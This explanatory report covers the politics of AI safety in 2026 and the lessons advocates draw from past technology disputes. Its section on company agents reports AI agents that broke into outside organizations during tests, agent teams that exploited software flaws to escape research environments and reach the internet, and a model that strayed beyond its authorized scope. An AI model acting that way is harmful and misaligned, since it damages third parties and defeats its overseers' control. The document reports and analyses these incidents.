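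Two courts have given different accounts of why this happened. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance' in criticizing the government", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel ban under a broader statute. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

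According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for advocating AI safety, and attributed the ban to the disputed contract terms. The Pentagon could cite occasions when Claude had refused government requests, including some involving threat assessments, and officers could not be sure it would work when they needed it.

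The quarrel probably began because of the contract. Anthropic's limit on weapons rested partly on the safety claim that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a person. But its limit on surveillance was about privacy, and neither limit had much to do with losing control of AI.

Judge Lin's finding is better evidence of why the government reacted so severely. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon also restricted what its contractors could buy. The restriction may have been punishment, or officials may have sincerely feared that a contractor's software would refuse an order. Safety was one grievance among several, as it was in Alvin Weinberg's removal from Oak Ridge. The dispute shows that refusing the government can hurt a company's business, but it is weaker evidence that admitting a risk can do so.

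### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

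The victim therefore forced this disclosure. OpenAI seems to have been slow to disclose the attack because it did not know what its agents had done, which is arguably more alarming than concealment. Once it knew, it was fairly open. On 26 August it published its report alongside reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

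Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations, as Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins itself, though Hugging Face's announcement two weeks earlier may have prompted Anthropic to check its tests.

| What happened in 2026 | Who disclosed it, and how soon | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, after three days; OpenAI's full report took six weeks | Paused some training for about two weeks |
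| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during faulty tests dating back to April | Anthropic, three to four months after the earliest tests | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| An OpenAI research model got limited internet access on 20 September | OpenAI, within about five days | Paused training and most other use of its most capable models for 11 days |

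The September pause led to the most concrete repairs. OpenAI set teams of agents to try to escape from its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, warned the software's maintainers, and tightened its monitoring.

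OpenAI also barred internet access while training its most advanced models and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. (NDTV dates the lapse to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.) The public can learn little from that total about how serious each incident was or how long OpenAI had known about it.

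OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on the 23rd, in a statement covered by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public had learned of the pause within days. A company that mainly wanted to look cautious might publicize a pause sooner than a restart, but it is also normal in computer security to fix a flaw before describing it in public.

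OpenAI was less forthcoming about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It shelved the model because, in internal tests, Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, according to Reuters. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, so the caution seems to have delayed a public release by only weeks.

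These disclosures are evidence against Russell's first sign, that the pro side hides or denies risks. They don't rule out hiding, because outsiders can count only disclosed incidents.

### A staff letter and a call to slow down

In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, because competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Russell had worried that colleagues would turn on honest engineers, but here the people running the research signed alongside their staff.

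On 12 September, Amodei published an essay with the same title as the letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them to learn about the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He said this had greatly sped up progress since the summer. He was also swayed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

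His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

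NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one option Amodei favours, a system of checkpoints in which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. He did not propose to stop training. In the essay's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of the risks was "something we could change with our actions". Amodei, who heads a company on the pro-AI side, thus holds the middle position that Russell said tribalism destroys.

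Three of Amodei's competitors supported his call to slow frontier development. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk had not backed any specific policy. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

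Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development. Both responses treated a safety proposal as part of a contest between countries. Such a dispute can discourage efforts to reduce AI's risks even when the two sides aren't arguing about whether AI is good or bad.

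On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AI companies were emphasizing security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

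Huang has his own interest here, since a slower industry might buy fewer of his chips. A company's announcement that its product broke into other people's computers is also odd advertising, even if it suggests how capable the product is. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. None of this proves that a particular warning is sincere, but actions that cost a company money are better evidence than statements. A company that only wants publicity is much less likely to delay a model than to issue a warning.

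### Or an attempt to shut out rivals?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few dominant companies asking for exemptions from competition law so that they could set everyone else's rules. He called them "a cartel by any other name". Sacks asked why the companies needed a law when they could agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He said that demanding regulation as a condition of stopping looked like blackmail.

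The letter's signatories had already described why stopping voluntarily is difficult. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both race ahead, and 12 if both slow down, counting the lower risk of disaster. If only one slows down, it gains 5 and its rival gains 14. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 10 when they could have had 12. An enforceable agreement to slow down would solve this problem.

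Companies that want to fix prices face the same problem and want the same solution, except that their customers pay for it. So Gomez's objection is reasonable, and a safety agreement differs from a cartel in what it limits and who can check it.

Amodei's more detailed proposal, published on 30 November, partly answers him. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law he wants would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models. Regulators could block their releases and training runs, states could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable to lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for those things. But a startup would face the same rules once its models were as advanced, and Amodei gave no figures for the capability thresholds, so it is not yet clear which models the law would cover.

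Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained that Amodei had written pages about keeping AI trustworthy and nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Karpf distrusts Amodei's plan for nearly the opposite reason. He accepts that an uncontrolled race is dangerous and does not want the industry to police itself. Unlike Russell's anti side, neither critic argues that the risks are insoluble.

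### How much the companies had slowed by December

In the sequel to his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no security incident had caused the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Diario TI adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, planned to add more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

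Anthropic also waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones, except in safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of that, and he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Sacks could fairly ask why Anthropic does not wait longer. The best answer is that a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals, as in the example of the two companies.

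A six-week training delay is also short given how fast the work has been going. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)). At that speed, a year brings as much progress as 104 weeks at the old pace. Stopping all progress for six weeks would reduce that to 92, and a training delay would not stop all progress.

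The public cannot check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The motive could be safety, commercial advantage or both. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, whereas the AEC had told a critic that its accident study did not exist. Mother Jones notes that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

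OpenAI was more open about its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. In November it published figures showing how perplexity had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Such figures could help outsiders track the pace of progress.

Google's behaviour is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's endorsement. The company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Some people who worry more than Amodei think Anthropic is also part of the problem. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, in the hope of setting a good example. But he still welcomes outside evaluators rather than rejecting every fix.

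### Employees who spoke out

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in early September. He said that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety, and warned that AI could kill everyone. He left before his shares vested, according to NDTV, so speaking out cost him money. Days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that also blamed commercial competition for making AI more dangerous, which suggests that he did not see Coxon's complaint as a betrayal. Some observers wondered whether the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, a possibility that Alberto mentions and sets aside.

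The cases of Coxon and the letter's signatories offer little evidence that AI insiders lose their standing for admitting a risk, but these people chose to speak publicly. Employees who are afraid to speak are harder to count, and the new evaluators could in principle give them another way to raise concerns.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, and said this kept its promises under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. thezvi also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

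Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it, even about a danger, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

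## Lessons that AI safety advocates have drawn from past technology disputes

People who want more caution over AI have drawn opposite lessons from past technology disputes. Some fear that AI safety will become one party's cause, as environmentalism did in the United States, and then stall. Others conclude from the campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power that the public can stop a technology even when rich companies want to sell it.

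### How American environmentalism became partisan

The most detailed argument for avoiding polarization comes from Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. He first shows that the American divide over the environment is unusual. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* cites a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich countries, in which the gap between left and right on climate was almost twice as large in the United States as anywhere else. Seven countries had no significant gap. General political hostility doesn't explain the American gap, because France and South Korea are about as divided as the United States overall but hardly divided on the environment.

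Environmental protection once had support in both American parties. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with Ronald Reagan's support. In 1990 more than 70% of each party wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Republicans already believed in small government at the time, so Heninger doubts that ideology turned them against environmental rules in the 1990s.

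He blames particular decisions instead. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his report, climate scientists and environmentalists sought allies among Democrats, above all Al Gore, and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed a lobby against climate policy in 1989, but most conservative think tanks took no public position on climate until about 1996.

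The Clinton administration made two proposals that opponents found easy to attack. In 1993 it proposed a tax on energy rather than carbon, so nuclear and hydroelectric plants would have paid it, and each exemption encouraged other industries to ask for one. In 1997 it agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits on developing countries' emissions, months after the Senate had voted unanimously against any such treaty.

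Heninger (2024), in *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, found little sign that the partisan split had helped the movement. In the 20 years after the split, Republican support for environmental spending fell steeply while Democratic support stayed about the same. Congress had passed most of the major environmental laws by 1990. Climate policy also came to depend on who was president. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump.

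### Bad choices or a clash of interests

*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, written like a conference referee's report, recommends rejecting Heninger's study. The reviewer thinks Gore and Clinton may deserve some blame, but found hardly any evidence about what environmental groups chose to do, or that Republicans would have worked with them. Heninger rules out several explanations and accepts the one left, which is risky when the true cause may not be on the list. The reviewer suggests fossil fuel companies as another cause. They were powerful enough to win over a party, but had little reason to try until the 1990s, when politicians first proposed policies that would cost them a lot of money.

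The international comparison is consistent with both accounts. The seven countries without a gap are Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Only Britain produces much oil or gas, so no party in the other six had a large domestic industry to defend.

If Heninger is right, AI safety advocates can prevent a partisan split by choosing their allies carefully, but if the reviewer is right, a split will come once the rules become expensive, however tactful the advocates are. One helpful difference from the fossil fuel industry is that the AI industry's money went to both sides of the argument over regulation in the 2026 midterms, and to candidates of both parties.

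### Keeping AI risk apart from other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, draws a stricter rule from the climate case. In its thought experiment, an astronomer discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how worried she can be about the asteroid. The essay criticizes leading figures in AI safety for doing much the same with housing, foreign policy and campus disputes.

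The essay separates "load-bearing" politics, which AI safety advocates need to win a treaty or a licensing law, from "hobby politics", which damages their credibility and doesn't help the cause. It proposes three rules: safety organizations should take no position on other issues, people in public roles should keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement should deliberately cultivate supporters on the left and the right. A message that appeals to everyone will not be enough, because companies that stand to lose money will try to make the issue look partisan.

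Simple arithmetic supports the rule. Suppose 60% of people agree with a movement about AI, and half of those agree with it on each of two unrelated issues. If the opinions are independent, only 15% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) agree with it on all three issues. In practice, political opinions are correlated, so the share would be higher, but most of those people would belong to the same party.

Heninger also warns against taking on allies' causes, but the climate case is weak evidence for this advice. According to the review, Heninger concedes in his report that it is unclear how far environmental groups had embraced social justice when the partisan split began. If they did so later, their other causes were a result of the partisanship rather than its origin.

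Some readers rejected the essay's advice. One argued that safety advocates' distaste for the left had already done harm by leading people worried about AI to join AI companies instead of opposing them from outside. The reply was that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, so the allies wouldn't agree on what the problem is.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London protest that brought together people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophe. Some of the protesters thought most uses of AI were frivolous. One participant said the two concerns need not compete. This fits the essay's rule, because a coalition can be broad while its demand stays narrow. Farmers, churches and consumer groups opposed GM crops together without having to agree about anything else.

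### Issues that stayed out of party politics

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe how a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can handle an issue for years, adjusting policy gradually and attracting little notice. A crisis or a new way of describing the issue can then bring in the political parties, and policy changes suddenly.

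The gun control debate followed this pattern. In 1977, members of the National Rifle Association who opposed gun control took over its annual convention, and the NRA changed from an organization concerned with hunting and marksmanship into a defender of the right to bear arms. Since then, many states have allowed people to carry guns without a permit, while others have let courts take guns from people judged dangerous.

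Some AI safety advocates want to keep the AI debate from becoming polarized, and cite aviation safety and the protection of the ozone layer as models. AI companies could fairly easily copy one idea from aviation. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which runs the scheme but does not regulate airlines. A similar scheme for AI incidents would protect insiders who speak up, and its database would give politicians of both parties the same facts.

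The ozone case is harder to repeat. The damage was visible once scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and a few companies made most of the chemicals that caused it. One of the largest, DuPont, was in a good position to sell the substitutes. An AI company that gives up its most advanced model has nothing comparable to sell instead.

Advocates also list nuclear power among the subjects that experts kept out of politics. This is an odd choice, because Baumgartner and Jones used it as a leading example of a closed group of insiders losing control of an issue. Keeping a subject out of party politics can also shut out critics. The Atomic Energy Commission, its congressional overseers and the industry managed reactor safety among themselves for years, and during that time the commission withheld its accident study.

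### Protests that stopped a technology

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that societies have almost never contained a useful general technology such as electricity. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, answers that electricity is a poor comparison because individual tinkerers developed it, rather than large companies caught up in a contest between countries. He chose six kinds of technology that had stronger commercial or strategic backing and had attracted protests, then estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the probability of each outcome.

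| Outcome | Estimated effect of protests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment related to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
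| First national bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |

For example, if Europe had a 40% chance of halting GM approvals without protests, Harrison thinks the protests raised it to 70–90%.

These figures are personal judgments. Harrison disclosed that he spent only two to four hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests himself. His first definition of the protests' effect also assumed that each outcome was certain once people had protested. If protests raise the chance of a ban from 60% to 70%, their effect is 10 points, but that definition would make it 40. Harrison corrected it after a reader pointed out the mistake.

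Harrison's separate study of GM crops is more thorough, based on 70 to 80 hours of work and a survey of six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Campaigners benefited from largely unrelated events, such as BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and from the support of Green politicians in several governments. Even small protests got a lot of press. Harrison concludes that people who joined the campaign cared more about injustice than about estimates of risk, and he advises AI protesters to name villains, as GM campaigners did when they called Monsanto "Monsatan".

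Harrison's advice may well be a sound way to draw people to protests, but following it would push the AI debate closer to the tribalism that Russell describes. The GM campaigners had no allies inside Monsanto to lose, whereas many people who work on AI safety are employed by the companies that protesters would be calling villains. Harrison himself worries that confrontation could alienate them.

The GM campaign also damaged research. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists destroyed crops and made the trials more expensive to protect. Harrison counts this as successful direct action. But scientists also use field trials to learn how a crop affects its surroundings, so the protesters probably stopped some safety work.

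### Whether AI is too rich and too important to stop

One reader objected that none of these movements had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that the stakes had been high before. Germany's 2010 decision to let its reactors run longer was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to their owners, but the government reversed it a year later. Some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons vital to their country's defence.

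In 2023 Harrison also believed that AI companies were lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year. The two AI networks spent more than $100 million on the 2026 elections alone, although one of them campaigned for stricter rules. That part of his argument is out of date, and the reader's objection has become stronger.

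Another reader noted that the public turned against nuclear power, GM crops and fossil fuels when people were already using them, whereas opponents of an AI system that could escape human control would have to stop it before anyone switched it on. Of Harrison's cases, the experiments on reflecting sunlight are the most similar, but universities ran them and had little money at stake.

### Allies with the wrong reasons

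Harrison measures whether protests worked rather than whether they were justified, and he agrees that Europe regulated GM crops too strictly. Successful but misguided protests trouble people who like technology in general but fear advanced AI. One programmer, who quit his job to work on one of AI's dangers, fears that AI will help people create pandemics, make totalitarian surveillance easier and gradually take control of critical systems. He wants AI development to slow down, but he thinks the common complaints about AI's water use, its errors and its effect on art are mostly weak, and he regrets the harm that reflexive opposition did to housing, nuclear power and GM crops.

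People who make those complaints would vote with him on whether to slow AI down, and successful movements usually include people with different values. He has decided to keep correcting arguments he thinks are wrong while saying more about where he agrees. He loses some goodwill this way, but it is probably the better policy, because engineers who see safety advocates repeat a false claim about water have a reason to doubt the advocates' claims about pandemics.

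### When half the country is enough

Some advocates think trying to avoid polarization is foolish. They argue that a polarized issue gets attention and wins over a committed half of the public, whose side may be in power after the next election. Others reply that half the public isn't enough to pass the laws advocates want, and that a movement that depends on a conflict can lose interest in ending it.

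Who is right depends partly on how many votes a measure needs. Suppose a chamber has 100 members, 55 from one party and 45 from the other, and is considering a law requiring safety audits. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Votes from the party with 55 | Votes from the party with 45 | Total | If it needs 51 | If it needs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members care | 24 | 20 | 44 | Fails | Fails |
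| Support in both parties | 35 | 28 | 63 | Passes | Passes |
| Polarized, larger party in favour | 53 | 3 | 56 | Passes | Fails |
| Polarized, smaller party in favour | 3 | 43 | 46 | Fails | Fails |

Polarization raises support from 44 votes to 56 if the larger party takes up the cause. This helps a cause that would otherwise be neglected when a bare majority is enough, but it does harm when the law needs 60 votes and both parties might have supported it. As the last row shows, a law that only one party wanted can also be reversed after the next election.

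American climate policy has followed this pattern. In 2022 Democrats passed the country's largest climate spending law through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The vote was 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to end or cut back many of the law's clean-energy tax credits, again by a vote of 51 to 50.

Most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate, which usually requires support from both parties. People who want Congress to regulate AI therefore have good reason to fear polarization, while those working in a state where one party dominates have less reason to fear it.

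Blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, because 41 senators can usually stop it. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the alliance against a federal ban on state AI laws as almost impossibly broad, and therefore very good at stopping things. But its members agree on little else, and Leicht doubts that anyone could easily redirect it. Such an alliance is enough for a movement that wants to prevent bad laws, but one that wants Congress to require audits needs allies who agree on what an audit should cover.

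The evidence on whether an issue needs partisan conflict to get attention is also mixed. Heninger found that books mentioned acid rain and the ozone layer most often in the early 1990s, before the parties had fully split, so those issues became well known without a partisan fight. But mentions of climate change started rising again in the mid-2000s, when the split was already deep. Other advocates say they can hardly think of an issue on which both sides agree. That may be because people stop discussing issues once they agree on them, which would make consensus look rarer than it is.

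### Evidence for the proposed remedies

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* calls alliances in both parties the most important remedy for polarization. Cohen's experiments support this, because people backed almost any welfare plan that their own party backed. But Republican voters continued to move away from Senator John McCain and Arnold Schwarzenegger's position on climate after McCain sponsored a climate bill in 2003 and Schwarzenegger promoted emissions trading as governor of California. A few well-known dissenters evidently can't win over a party's voters when its leaders disagree with them. AI safety has started with more Republican sympathizers than that, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, but Trump's opinion probably matters more than theirs.

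Advice to keep demands narrow can mean limiting their subject or limiting their ambition. Advocates give up little by limiting the subject, for example by asking for safety audits without taking a position on immigration, so this is worth trying even on thin evidence. Limiting ambition requires larger concessions. SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 had failed partly because it left out audits and the power to stop a release. AI Impacts recommends well-designed proposals rather than weak ones, and warns that losing a fight over a flawed bill gives opponents something to rally around. This advice is sensible, but a bill's flaws are much easier to recognize after it has lost.

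The lesson with the best experimental support is that technical work should be kept separate from campaigning. Campbell and Kay's work on solution aversion suggests that a scientist who reports a danger without proposing a policy gives people less reason to reject the finding. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, did the opposite when he said conserving energy would be right "even if the theory of global warming is wrong". Anyone who suspected the science was an excuse for the policy could quote him. AI Impacts adds that scientists can state their uncertainty in numbers without losing the public's trust.

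However, policy gains from technical work alone have proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and with parts of the EU's AI Act, which the EU then moved to delay and weaken. Neither had a large movement to defend it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that experts raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action, and that violence may have been a foreseeable result.

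Leicht fears that protesters would make reasonable safety organizations look like cranks, but this does not always happen. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, was unpopular. Yet Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that the group greatly raised the profile of home insulation and that more moderate groups benefited. Social Change Lab also warns that violence can discredit everyone.

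The ozone campaign shows how experts and protesters can help each other in separate roles. Scientists advising the American government argued for a stricter treaty, while Friends of the Earth organized boycotts of aerosol sprays in Britain. The British industry eventually dropped its opposition to regulation. Countries tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990, although Harrison thinks the protests made this only 1 to 10 percentage points more likely.
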